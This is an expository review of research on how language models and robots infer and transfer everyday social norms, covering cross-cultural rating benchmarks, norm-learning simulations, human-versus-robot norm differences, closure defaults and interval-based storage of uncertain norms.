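*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* tested whether models can predict how norms differ between communities, which the American results don't show. It used the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which covers 150 pairs and 90 societies. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each estimated the average rating that people in a named society would give, on the survey's scale from −2.5 to +2.5.

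For each pair, the researchers compared how much the estimates varied between societies with how much the survey means varied. They also correlated the estimates with the survey means across societies, which shows whether a model predicts where a behaviour is more acceptable. The correlation within one society shows how well a model predicts which behaviours are more acceptable there.

| Model | Size of estimated differences between societies (survey = 1) | Correlation across societies | Correlation within one society | Mean absolute error |
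|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

All four models predicted differences between societies that were less than half their measured size. Some of the measured variation is sampling noise, and removing it raises the ratio of predicted to measured variation to between 0.47 and 0.54 for the four models. The researchers first noticed the pattern in GPT-5's answers and registered it as a prediction before testing the other three models.

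The correlations across societies are also low, though they vary a lot by behaviour. GPT-5's averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.07 for talking, which a robot is far more likely to do. All four models did better on behaviours that people consider vulgar, possibly because people write more about how countries differ in their attitudes to kissing than in their attitudes to talking.

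The errors in the last column are larger than they look because this scale spans 5 points and the American one spans 9. GPT-5's error of 0.87 equals about 1.6 points on the 0–9 scale, roughly twice its error on the American grid. In the average society, GPT-5 had a smaller error than 55% of respondents, GPT-5.4 than 46%, Gemini 3.1 Pro than 58% and Claude Opus 4.6 than 82%. In each model's worst society by this measure, the share was between 2% and 17%.

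Some of the error arises because the models spread their ratings too widely within a society, by a factor of 1.58 for GPT-5, and a designer can correct this. The models make acceptable behaviours look too acceptable and unacceptable ones too unacceptable. Since GPT-5's ratings have a correlation of 0.86 with the survey's, the best correction is to multiply their distance from GPT-5's own average by 0.86/1.58, or about 0.54. If GPT-5 places a behaviour 2 points below its average for a society, the survey mean is probably about 1.1 points below the survey's average. Leaving aside any general shift in level, this should reduce the error by around 40%. Finding the factor requires human ratings, but these can come from settings already surveyed, so existing survey data can improve a model's estimates for an unsurveyed setting such as a courthouse.

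### Naming the community

The obvious way to get norms for a courthouse in Algeria is to ask a model about Algerians. The figures for the four models allow a rough test of how much this helps. Take a pair's average over all 90 societies as the starting point. If a designer ignores the society and uses that average, her mean squared error is the variance between societies. If she adds a model's estimated differences, it becomes

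1 + c² − 2rc

in units of that variance, where c is the size of the model's differences relative to the survey's and r is the correlation across societies.

Naming the society reduces the squared error by about 2% for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 and 9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and increases it very slightly for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are approximate because they are calculated as if averages over 150 pairs held for every pair. The gain will be larger for kissing, but for most behaviours naming the society helps very little.

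The formula also shows that the models' main problem is poor information about which societies are stricter about what, rather than the small size of the differences they predict. The error is lowest when c equals r, so a model with a correlation of 0.27 should estimate differences at about a quarter of their real size. GPT-5's estimates are nearly twice that size. If a designer scaled them up to match the measured differences, the squared error would be about 46% larger than if she had ignored the society.

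The researchers tried several prompts that might bring out such information. Asking in the survey's local language modestly raised the correlation across societies, by 0.04 to 0.12 in a test on 16 societies. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, so comparing them involves no difference in wording. None of the four models recovered the surveyed difference between them, whether asked in English or Arabic.

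The researchers also asked GPT-5 about university students, who made up about 70% of the survey's respondents. Its estimates changed considerably but barely improved, with a correlation of 0.30 instead of 0.28. Students' average ratings were almost identical to everyone's, so there was little to gain from asking about students specifically. Still, the result suggests that when designers ask about a narrower community, such as the staff of one hospital, a model may change its answers in ways unrelated to how that community differs from other people.

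A designer who names no community still gets the norms of a particular kind of society. When no society was named, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's estimates were closest to its own for Australia, followed by the United States.

A language model can estimate which behaviours are more acceptable than others in an unsurveyed setting, such as a courthouse, though less accurately in some regions. GPT-5's correlation within a society averaged 0.89 in the West and 0.78 in Africa. If the community is also unsurveyed, a robot's designer has to learn its overall strictness and particular sensitivities from people. Overall strictness takes only a few dozen ratings to estimate. For sensitivities, the designer could ask local people about vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour in familiar places, then use the Moral Flavours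 Model to apply their answers to the courthouse.

### Were the test settings really new to the models?

Researchers can leave a column of ratings out when fitting a formula, but they can't remove mentions of buses and churches from the text a commercial model trained on, and this affects the results.

The ratings may have been in the training text. Price and Bouffard published their study in 1974, and the American ratings date from January 2023, more than two years before the tests. Strimling and colleagues don't report checking for this. Their results make simple copying unlikely, since a model that had memorised the table would not have rated waving to a friend 4.70 points too low. The Global Study appeared in 2025, and a newer model trained on its ratings might be expected to match them better, but GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, agreed with them slightly less than GPT-5 did. This is only weak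 evidence against copying, because the two models ran with different reasoning settings.

The training text also contains a great deal about the settings in both grids, such as advice about job interviews, complaints about cinema audiences and stories set in bars. Language models learn about norms from such text, so using it is legitimate. But the errors of 0.68 to 0.87 on the American grid are for settings that people write about constantly.

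An unsurveyed setting can still be well known. Neither grid has a column for courthouses, but there is plenty of advice on how to dress for court and when to stand. A model will probably predict norms better there than in a community centre's kitchen or a hospital library.

The existing results are not enough to determine the size of that drop. The closest evidence is that the four models' errors in the 90 societies were smaller for more developed countries, which presumably appear more often in the training text. But most of this gap, and for some models all of it, disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual a society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied.

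Training text also comes from different decades, so a model that can't tell how a norm has changed may give a designer an outdated one. The researchers asked the four models to estimate ratings for 2003 and for the present, then compared the differences between the two estimates with the changes between two real surveys. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right for 65% of pairs. The other three models did worse than the 56% that would come from always guessing that a norm had become more permissive.

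### Invented norms and newer models

One way to rule out that a model learned norms from its training text is to invent the norms. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) made up or adapted 48 rules for groups of AI agents that discuss exam questions, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". A newcomer agent, running on the small model Gemma-3 4B, didn't know the group's rule, and the other agents refused to share their answers when it broke the rule. With only a memory of its last ten discussions, the newcomer largely failed to learn the rules, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Claude Sonnet, a stronger model, also largely failed to follow them from memory alone.

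Adding a component that looks for the group's rule and edits the newcomer's messages helped considerably, but the results depended on the type of rule and the model. The agents copied the group's meaningless habits along with its rules, even when the researchers penalised them for it.

The experiment is relevant to the norms of a setting that nobody could work out from general knowledge. If visitors to one courthouse always leave the front bench free for jurors, a model can only learn this from people there, and it might also copy their habit of hanging coats on the radiator. The experiment's rules are about wording, so it doesn't measure how well a model would rate behaviour in an invented place.

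*Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) comes closer to a transfer test. Two small models, Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-8B, inferred a culture's norms from repeated interactions, and the researchers then tested the models on held-out scenarios. The inferred norms raised the social reputation score by 0.12 points for Gemma4-E4B and 0.06 for Qwen3-8B, though Qwen3-8B gained nothing for Saudi Arabia. These gains can't be compared with the figures from the two grids, because a reputation score doesn't measure error against surveyed ratings.

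The newest models in the grid studies are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. These may well have smaller errors, but GPT-5 had a larger average error than GPT-4.5 even though it correlated better with American ratings, so a designer should test a new model before relying on it. Testing matters even more for open models, which a robot could run without an internet connection. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that open models rated the wrongness and social appropriateness of situations higher than people did, while closed models other than Claude gave ratings close to people's.

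A researcher could test a model for use in unsurveyed settings by collecting new ratings, after the model's training ended, in places that people seldom write about. She could also describe an invented place in a paragraph, have people and the model rate the same behaviours in it, and compare their ratings. People might disagree more about a place none of them has visited, in which case she would need more than 40 raters per cell to get means as precise as those in the American grid.

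## Where does transfer break down?

An average error, such as GPT-4.5's 0.68 points on the American grid, measures how far predictions miss but doesn't explain why. Some misses come from errors that language models share, or from how little they know about cultural differences. Others would remain even if a model reproduced every survey perfectly. People in the new setting may follow a local convention that nothing about the place reveals. The norm may depend on a physical detail that the description leaves out, such as whether a cup is clean. Or the survey question may have been about what people may do, while the designer needs to know what a robot may do. Each cause makes different transfer routes fail, so a designer who knows the cause knows what kind of data would help.

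### Conventions that only the locals know

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, give the example of a care home's common room, where people have unwritten rules about changing the television channel and lining up for snacks. A robot could know everything about care homes in general and still get these wrong. To measure how well an AI system picks up such rules, the researchers wrote 50 arbitrary norms that no general knowledge would suggest. They fall into four families:

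- access norms say which zone, door or seats someone may use
- procedure norms say how or when to move, for example in which direction to walk around the room
- coordination norms give a queue a required shape, such as a zigzag
- allocation norms decide who gets a seat or a door, in some cases by the colour of people's shirts

The tests take place in simple grid worlds laid out as a café, a post office, a cinema and similar places. A language model controls a newcomer to a community that follows one of the norms. The simulator allows forbidden moves but marks whoever makes one with a red X, which everybody can see for one step. The newcomer has 200 steps to pursue its own goals, watch the others and write down its belief about the norm. It then enters the test episodes with its final belief and receives no further corrections. It succeeds only if it reaches both of its goals without violating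 the norm. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so a planner that ignores norms scores zero.

| Newcomer | Success, same layout | Success, unseen layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Network trained by trial and error on images | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Best human attempt at each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

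The human score is probably higher than an average person's would be, because the table counts only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty participants tried two norms each from a set of 25, so each norm had about four attempts.

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds twice as often when it has the norm, so its main difficulty is finding the norm rather than following it. Moving to an unseen layout lowers the stronger models' scores only slightly. Opus 5's score drops by 4 points, which could be chance, because with 150 episodes per condition its standard error is at least 4 points. A model that can put a community's norm into words can apply it in another room. The network trained by trial and error nearly always failed in a new room despite a million steps of practice on each norm, presumably because it had learned which moves to make in the old room.

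This result is encouraging for a robot that has learned one hospital ward's customs and moves to another ward with the same staff. But the researchers kept the norm fixed when they changed the layout, so the result doesn't show that one care home's customs hold in another.

The models learn poorly from other people's behaviour. Their beliefs about the norm improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw someone else punished, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not come within six squares of a member of another group. It watched others do so 173 times without punishment and kept the belief until it received a penalty for a move of its own. Most human participants reported learning from others, or equally from others and from their own mistakes. A robot that learns like these models would learn what offends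 people mainly by offending them.

Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model on some norms from a family and tested it on others from the same family. Its success rate rose from 0% to 13.7% at best, and it still barely used other agents' behavior. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol was more encouraging. For eight norms it had mastered, the researchers gave all the other agents an unrelated habit that nobody enforced. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and it kept a perfect score on six of the eight. By contrast, the small model in Wynn and colleagues' experiment copied its group's meaningless habits.

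### Conventions without a visible punishment

Real communities seldom explicitly mark someone who breaks a norm. In *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) tested whether models can infer a norm from other people's example alone. They wrote 38 group chats of 20 to 34 messages each, in which two or three messages show the group following an unstated norm. One group answers bad news with a practical question instead of sympathy. Others deflect praise or reply to yes/no questions with a single word. The model then writes the next message, and a second model judges whether it follows the norm.

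The researchers discarded every scenario in which a standard assistant complied without seeing the examples. Ordinary politeness therefore tends to fail this test by design, so the scores don't estimate how often a model would blunder in a typical group chat.

When simply told to write the next message, eight models followed the group chat's norm in 33.2% of scenarios on average. Asking them to fit the group's tone and habits barely changed the average (32.2%). Telling them that the chat might contain a repeated local pattern or norm raised it to 46.1%, but most of the models' results can't be inferred from that average. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 36.8% to 84.2% and Claude Fable 5 from 47.4% to 81.6%, while GPT-5.5 gained less than 3 points and Mistral Medium 3.1 lost about 10. So at least two of the models could infer the norm from the examples but often did so only when told there might be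 one.

With only 38 scenarios, the scores' 95% intervals are often about 30 points wide. The scores are also probably a little low. A person who checked 100 of the replies rated 38% compliant, compared with 29% for the judge model. The judge was a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Winiarek and colleagues saw the same overall pattern with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge.

### Which routes survive a local convention

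Two cafés on the same street can have the same furniture, staff roles and entry in every taxonomy but different rules about who sits at the window. Composing norms from features, borrowing them from similar places and inheriting them from a class would all predict the same rules for both. A language model given only a café's name and type will do the same. A knowledge base helps only if someone who knows the café has added its rule.

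When transfer from similar settings fails, a language model can still predict the norm if it has seen how the community behaves or has been given the rule in words. Similarity also remains useful in one narrow case, because a setting run by the same people is a good source even if it looks nothing like the new one. Ordinary similarity measures compare appearance or purpose, so they would miss this connection, but a designer could add a feature for who runs each setting.

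A robot that is told a rule may still not follow it. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates a household robot over six separate weeks, with 750 scored episodes. In one week, a family celebrates Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, and the robot receives the family's norms explicitly. Across the benchmark, models tended to do worse when they had to carry out a request within safety constraints and household rules. Models also have to remember conventions that apply to one person. A resident who says "It's raining" may want an umbrella, or a rain jacket if he cycles to work, or nothing if he drives, and the robot can learn which only from earlier conversations.

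### Details that a short description leaves out

The cells of a behaviour-setting grid have labels such as "writing on a bus", but a robot has to act on a particular object in a particular state. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) describes someone in a shared kitchen who asks for a mug when there are three nearby, one clean and two with leftover coffee. The same request in the same kitchen refers to the clean mug if the person is about to have a drink, and probably to the dirty ones if they are tidying up after an event.

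The researchers first wrote 120 such scenes and had 210 people choose the object the speaker meant, with nine or ten people per scene. They kept the 51 scenes in which the object their norm predicted got the most votes or tied for first. A program then varied the objects and places to generate 9,000 scenes in seven settings, including a restaurant, a library and a garden. The generated scenes cover two conflicts between norms and seven norms about serving, cooking and cleaning, such as serving with clean items and not clearing away things someone is using. In 4,000 of these scenes, the request is only "pick it up".

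| Information given to the model | GPT-4.1 | Average of 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the scene | 57.0% | 45% |
| Description plus a formal list of objects and properties | 59.6% | 44% |
| The same, plus the list of norms | 99.6% | 71% |

The descriptions already mention which mugs are dirty, and the formal list makes this unambiguous. So the models' errors can't be due to missing information about the objects. The models failed to connect that information to an unstated norm.

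The list contained exactly the norms from which the researchers derived the right answers, which makes the 99.6% less impressive. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen wouldn't know which norms matter. Still, the norms are short, and the researchers apply them across seven settings, so a designer could store them once and use them widely.

It also isn't clear that 57% is a bad score, because a single person often wouldn't have given the "right" answer either. Pooled over the nine categories, people chose only the predicted object in half of their answers, included it with others in a third, and left it out in a sixth. The comparison is loose because people could tick several objects. People agreed least when norms conflicted. When a hazard competed with a dirty item, 37.0% chose only the predicted object, and in the library conflict, where the robot had to prioritize dirty items on the floor over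 books, 31.1% did.

Abrams and colleagues report that models which did well on cooking with clean tools tended to do badly on the conflict between hazards and dirt. They suspect that models put the task ahead of safety. They may be right, but the correlation covers only a dozen models, most of them small, and could easily be chance. None of the models is newer than 2025, and a current one might do much better without the list.

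### What video adds

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) directly tests how much a description of a situation leaves out, using 1,853 questions about 1,077 clips of first-person video. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the person filming must weigh the safety of keeping their distance against a good partner's duty to help. The right choice is to get to dry ground first. For each question, the model sees five options and must choose both the most appropriate action and the best reason for it. People got both parts right on 92.4% of questions, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 53.7%. Always picking the same option would score 25.3%.

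Some models took the test in three forms: with the question alone, with a written description of the clip, and with the video.

| Model | Question only | Written description | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2% | 30.7% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.2% | 14.7% | 41.7% |

For these models, the description gave 8% to 39% of the improvement that the video did. Rezaei and colleagues go too far in taking their results as proof that language is fundamentally limited in capturing things like distance and visible emotion, because Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the descriptions, and a better observer would have written better ones. Models that reason at length before answering also gained much more from the same text. OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 15.0% to 41.5% with the descriptions, slightly above GPT-4o with the video. In one case, however, o3-mini chose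 to hold a railing in a scene that had none, an error that seeing the clip would have prevented.

Models can also misjudge norms when they perceive the scene correctly. The researchers read the models' reasoning on 100 questions and attributed over 70% of the errors to judgments about norms and under 25% to perception. Ranking two norms in the wrong order accounted for a larger share of errors in better models, and for the largest share in people.

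All the annotators were American. The researchers chose questions that models couldn't answer without the video, so the benchmark is harder than everyday situations. The models are also over a year old.

*NormAct* (2026) uses simulated tasks to test whether an AI agent notices such details without being told to. The task never mentions the norm, and only something in the scene points to it, such as water running in a sink, a line of people at a pickup point, or a needed object in someone else's bedroom. Reaching the goal and respecting the norm are scored separately, so an agent that fetches the object from the bedroom can reach the goal but violate the norm.

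### Which routes survive missing detail

Similarity and taxonomies fail when a norm depends on an object's state, because they work at the level of the setting, and any kitchen can contain a dirty mug. Composition can still work if the features include the object's state, its owner and whether someone is using it, none of which ordinary grids record. Knowledge bases do fairly well if their entries state conditions, as NormBank's do, and the robot can check those conditions with its sensors. A language model that has only a written description will miss whatever the description leaves out, and a model with a camera will miss less.

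*EgoNormia* also includes a test of retrieval. When GPT-4o was given the five stored examples most similar to each new question, its score rose from 39.8% to 49.2%. Five random examples raised it only to 41.3%, so most of the gain came from the examples' similarity to the question. But the new questions came from the same video collection as the stored examples, which makes this weaker evidence about unsurveyed settings. On 11 questions about footage of robot assistants, GPT-4o got 5 right with retrieval, which was more than it got without retrieval, while people got 8. However, 11 questions are too few to show much.

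### A robot doing what people may do

The American grid, the Global Study, Social Chemistry 101 and NormBank all describe how people should behave towards other people. Some smaller collections, such as MannersDB+ and Li, Milani and colleagues' survey on household robots, include questions about robots. If people hold robots to different norms, even a perfect prediction of how they would rate a person's behaviour is the wrong number for a robot to use.

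The best measurement of such a difference comes from economics. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,153 British adults about a game in which one player decides how to divide £10 with another, who has no say. Half rated the 11 possible splits as a person's choice, and half as the choice of a language model that a person had asked to decide for them. Ratings ran from −1 (very inappropriate) to +1 (very appropriate). Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating, which encouraged them to report the shared norm rather than their own taste.

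In a second experiment, 1,505 American adults rated how appropriate it is to reject an offer when rejection leaves both players with nothing. The table shows how much the average rating changes when a language model replaces a person in one of the roles.

| Share of 10 for the other player | A model chooses the split | A person rejects a model's offer | A model rejects a person's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
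| 0 | −0.10* | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| 2 | −0.17* | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| 4 | −0.21* | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| 5 | −0.20* | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 6 | −0.12* | +0.12* | +0.05 |
| 8 | −0.06 | +0.15* | +0.02 |
| 10 | +0.07 | +0.17* | −0.01 |

Asterisks mark differences that remain significant after a correction for 11 comparisons.

People rated an equal split most appropriate whether a person or a model chose it, so that part of the norm didn't change. But they rated 8 of the 11 splits lower when a model chose them, by up to 0.21 points. On the 0–9 scale of the American grid, a 0.21-point drop would be about 0.9 points, more than GPT-4.5's average error there. Even the equal split was rated 0.20 points lower. Since an equal split is hard to object to, part of the penalty is probably for leaving the decision to a machine.

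People found it no less appropriate to reject a stingy offer from a model than one from a person, and they found it more acceptable to reject a generous offer if it came from a model. When the model did the rejecting, ratings didn't differ significantly overall from those for a person, and Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't object to machines enforcing fairness norms. People may still object slightly, because the study could reliably detect only effects that were moderately small or larger, and ratings for rejecting each of the three lowest offers were slightly lower when the model did it.

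These experiments are about software dividing money, and people may react differently to a robot in a corridor. They do show that a designer can't correct human ratings with a single adjustment for machines, because the size of the change depends on the act and on who does it.

### Moral dilemmas, rudeness and blame

Studies of moral dilemmas disagree about whether people apply the same norms to robots as to humans. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 people and concludes that people apply different moral norms to human and robot agents. But *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz) reports three studies of a national security dilemma in which people seemed to apply the same norms to both, yet assigned them different amounts of blame. A planner needs the norm, which concerns what one should do, whereas blame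 comes afterwards and affects how people treat a robot that has made a mistake. A survey of blame alone could suggest a difference in norms where there is none.

We can't infer much about libraries or kitchens from either dilemma. *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024) is more relevant because it used acted scenes of robots serving customers. Participants judged an impolite robot less harshly if the person had been impolite first, but they still generally found its rudeness unacceptable. People may forgive a waiter who snaps back at a rude customer, but a robot that copied this human norm would generally offend them.

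A robot's maker needs a study in which people rate the same everyday acts for both humans and robots. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) describes two such studies by de Graaf and Malle. People read about behaviours by either a human or a robot and judged how desirable, intentional and surprising they were. One set of behaviours got similar judgments for both actors, and another set got different ones. The 2024 paper then had language models rate the same descriptions, once with a human and once with a robot, on a scale from −5 to 5. A designer can copy this procedure to see where a model predicts different judgments for humans and robots, but would still have to check those predictions against people's ratings.

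### Which routes survive a change of actor

This cause of failure lies in the source data, so it affects every route that starts from people's ratings, however well the route works. For example, even a perfect taxonomy would pass on any wrong norm in the ratings.

Composition can handle a change from a human to a robot actor by making the actor one of the features. The designer needs a survey that varies the actor separately, and the economic games suggest that she will also need interactions between actor and behaviour. If the gap between human and robot ratings depended on the behaviour but barely on the setting, she could measure it in familiar places and apply it in the courthouse. Testing ten behaviours in three settings with both actors, at 40 ratings for each combination, would take 2,400 ratings. No study has tested whether the gap is that stable across settings.

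A language model can answer a question about a robot without robot data, which the other routes can't do. But the studies on the American grid tested the models only on questions about people, so the models' small errors in those studies don't apply to robots.

Surveys also leave out some behaviors. They cover acts such as eating, kissing and crying on a bus, but a delivery robot does none of these. It may instead park at a charger in the corridor, film everyone it passes or stop suddenly when its path is blocked. Human norms about loitering or photography are at best a rough guide to such acts.

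### Signs of trouble before acting

Before a robot relies on a transferred norm, it can watch people for signs that the local rules differ. One sign is that people take a longer route than they need to. In NormGym, the shortest route always broke the local rule. If visitors to a courthouse walk around an empty stretch of floor, or leave a row of seats free in a crowded room, they may well be following a rule the robot doesn't have. If people often do something in full view and nobody reacts, the robot can probably drop a borrowed prohibition against it, though the exemption may apply only to staff, or only to humans and not robots.

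Transfer also depends on the kind of act. Rules about who may enter and in what order, where to queue, and who gets the last chair tend to be local because many arrangements would work equally well. A norm against spitting is much less likely to vary between courthouses, since vulgarity depends little on the setting.

To check whether a missing detail matters, a robot can ask a language model for the same rating twice with one fact changed, such as whether a mug is clean or half full, or whether a book is on a shelf or next to an open notebook. If the two ratings are far apart, the norm depends on that fact, and a prediction made without it is a guess. A robot that can't see the fact should treat the predicted norm as doubtful.

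Transfer may also break down when two norms apply at once and recommend different acts. People agreed less about the two such conflicts in Abrams and colleagues' study than about most of the single norms, so even a survey of that exact scene might not give a clear answer. Other warning signs are ratings that vary widely across the source settings, estimates that differ widely between models, and any prescription copied from another setting.

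To account for the change of actor from person to robot, the robot needs a record of where each norm came from. A rating of human behavior deserves less trust when the robot is about to decide something on someone's behalf, divide a limited good or answer rudeness with rudeness.

Researchers have not yet tested how well these signs predict errors. They could do so in a held-out setting test if they recorded the signs for each hidden cell before comparing the prediction with the rating. The signs don't have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose one in five transferred norms is wrong, and a sign appears for 60% of the wrong norms and 15% of the right ones. The robot would flag 24% of its norms, and half of those would be wrong, compared with about one in ten of the rest.

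## What should a robot do when an inferred norm is uncertain?

A robot that has noticed signs of failed transfer must still choose whether to act on the doubtful norm, hold back, or ask somebody. Sometimes it won't have even a doubtful norm. For example, a courthouse robot may have thirty norms in memory, none of which covers waiting beside a courtroom door.

### Defaults for acts that no rule covers

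A closure principle is a rule for cases the norms don't cover. Natural liberty allows whatever the norms don't forbid, while residual prohibition forbids whatever they don't allow. Robot designers have sometimes chosen natural liberty without discussing the choice, as in Malle and colleagues' Starting Norm Base and Tan and colleagues' ownership rules.

Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, tested which principle people infer from the rules they learn. People who learned prohibitions tended to infer natural liberty, meaning that whatever isn't prohibited is allowed. People who learned permissions tended to infer residual prohibition, meaning that whatever isn't permitted is forbidden. Those who learned both kinds of rule leaned somewhat towards natural liberty. The evidence for residual prohibition was weaker at first, because in two of the experiments, with 114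 and 49 people, only those who had learned prohibitions gave answers that differed reliably from chance.

Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, found a much clearer pattern with the same kind of task. Three groups of 40 adults read about a farm with four barns and a rule book for mice that has only two rules, one for the red barn and one for the yellow barn. The first group read that mice are allowed to visit those two barns, the second that they must not, and the third that they must. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 6, how permissible, forbidden and obligatory it is for a particular mouse to visit the green barn.

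| The two rules | Green barn permissible | Green barn forbidden | Green barn obligatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
| Prohibitions | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Obligations | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

The usual explanation is that learners assume their teacher is helpful, knows all the rules, and mentions the most informative ones. If most barns are open, it makes sense to list the closed ones. One of Gaus and Nichols' participants reasoned that "if the Green barn was off limits, there would be a rule specifying that".

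A robot can reasonably infer unstated rules from what an instruction leaves out. If a clinic manager tells it "you may use the lobby and the main corridor", she probably means that it should stay out of everywhere else. If she says "don't go into the isolation ward", she probably means that the other wards are fine. The same reasoning doesn't work for survey data. The American grid leaves out behaviours for reasons unrelated to whether people accept them, so the robot can't infer from a behaviour's absence whether people accept it.

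A robot that has only a list of duties, such as "deliver the medication" and "announce yourself", is in a harder position. Adults who had learned a mouse's obligations rated the permissibility of the green barn 4.02 on average, not reliably different from the midpoint of 3.5. The standard deviation was 2.27, close to the largest possible for that average, so people must have split between the two ends of the scale. Some thought the mouse could go where it liked once it had done its duty, and others that it should go only where it had to.

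After learning obligations, 23 of 33 children aged four to six answered that the green barn wasn't okay. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), which tested 115 adults and 120 children, reports that children who learned prohibitions were also restrictive about new acts until about age five. Stegall and colleagues suspect that adults in cultures with strict norms might also read a list of obligations restrictively. Nobody has tested this, so a designer shouldn't assume that a manager in another country will leave the same things unsaid.

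### Which default suits which act

Gaus and Nichols defend natural liberty because open societies constantly meet new circumstances, and people explore these better if they don't need permission first. A similar argument applies to robots. A robot that wrongly assumes an act is forbidden won't do it, so nobody corrects the mistake, whereas if it wrongly assumes the act is allowed, somebody may object and the robot can learn from that. But other people bear the consequences of the robot's experiments. In later experiments, Gaus and Nichols found that people were less inclined to infer liberty when the act could do harm.

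It seems sensible to choose a default for each kind of act. Natural liberty suits acts that the robot can stop at once and that barely inconvenience bystanders, such as driving down an open corridor or waiting against a wall. Residual prohibition suits acts that the robot can't undo or that involve someone's body, belongings or private information, such as filming a patient or throwing away a bag. It is also the safer default for any act the designers never considered.

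A robot can cause harm by holding back. If it stops in a doorway because it has no norm for the next room, it blocks the way for other people. Its designers need to give it a place to wait that people are known to accept, and a few duties that apply even when other norms are uncertain, such as calling for help when someone has fallen.

The best default also depends on the setting. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017) used a yes/no recognition test like Malle and colleagues' in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*. People accepted 43% of the permissions copied from other scenes to a library and 75% of those copied to a jogging path, so natural liberty would be a much worse guess in the library. A robot can therefore choose a better default even if it knows only how strict a new place is.

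### Storing doubt with the norm

A robot that stores a norm as "allowed" or "forbidden" can't tell a well-supported norm from a guess. A probability is better, but 0.5 could mean that nobody has answered the question or that a thousand people have and are evenly split. *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, 2017) proposes storing two numbers between 0 and 1, α and β. The idea comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical framework for combining uncertain evidence.

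An interval [α, β] can describe the evidence about a norm such as "phoning is allowed in the courthouse corridor". Here α is the weight of evidence for the norm, 1 − β is the weight of evidence against it, and β − α is the weight not yet assigned to either side. The interval [0, 1] therefore means that the robot knows nothing about the norm, and [0.5, 0.5] means that it has plenty of evidence and people disagree.

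The robot starts at [0, 1] and updates both numbers after each report. For a single norm and a plain yes or no, the update comes down to a weighted average:

new α = p₁ × old α + p₂ × answer

new β = p₁ × old β + p₂ × answer

A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1 and set how much the robot trusts what it already believes against the new report. With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.2, four invented reports give these results:

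| Report | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | [0, 1] | 1 |
| An usher says yes | [0.20, 1.00] | 0.80 |
| A visitor says yes | [0.36, 1.00] | 0.64 |
| A clerk says no | [0.29, 0.80] | 0.51 |
| Another visitor says yes | [0.43, 0.84] | 0.41 |

After the clerk's answer, for example, α is 0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.29 and β is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80. Sarathy and colleagues also let each source have its own weight. If the robot gave the clerk's answer a weight of 0.5 because she works there, the interval would become [0.18, 0.50].

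With fixed weights, later reports count more than earlier ones. The same three yeses and one no give [0.49, 0.90] if the no comes first and [0.39, 0.80] if it comes last. This is useful if norms are changing. Otherwise, a designer can reduce the effect by giving later reports smaller weights.

The width of the interval depends on how many reports the robot has and how much weight they get, not on whether people agree. In the answers Sarathy and colleagues used to test their algorithm, everyone accepted reading in a library, and the algorithm gave an interval of [0.63, 1.0]. Only 42% accepted talking there, and the interval was [0.27, 0.64]. Both are 0.37 wide. Agreement affects the centre, but the centre starts at 0.5 and moves slowly, so even for reading it is only 0.82.

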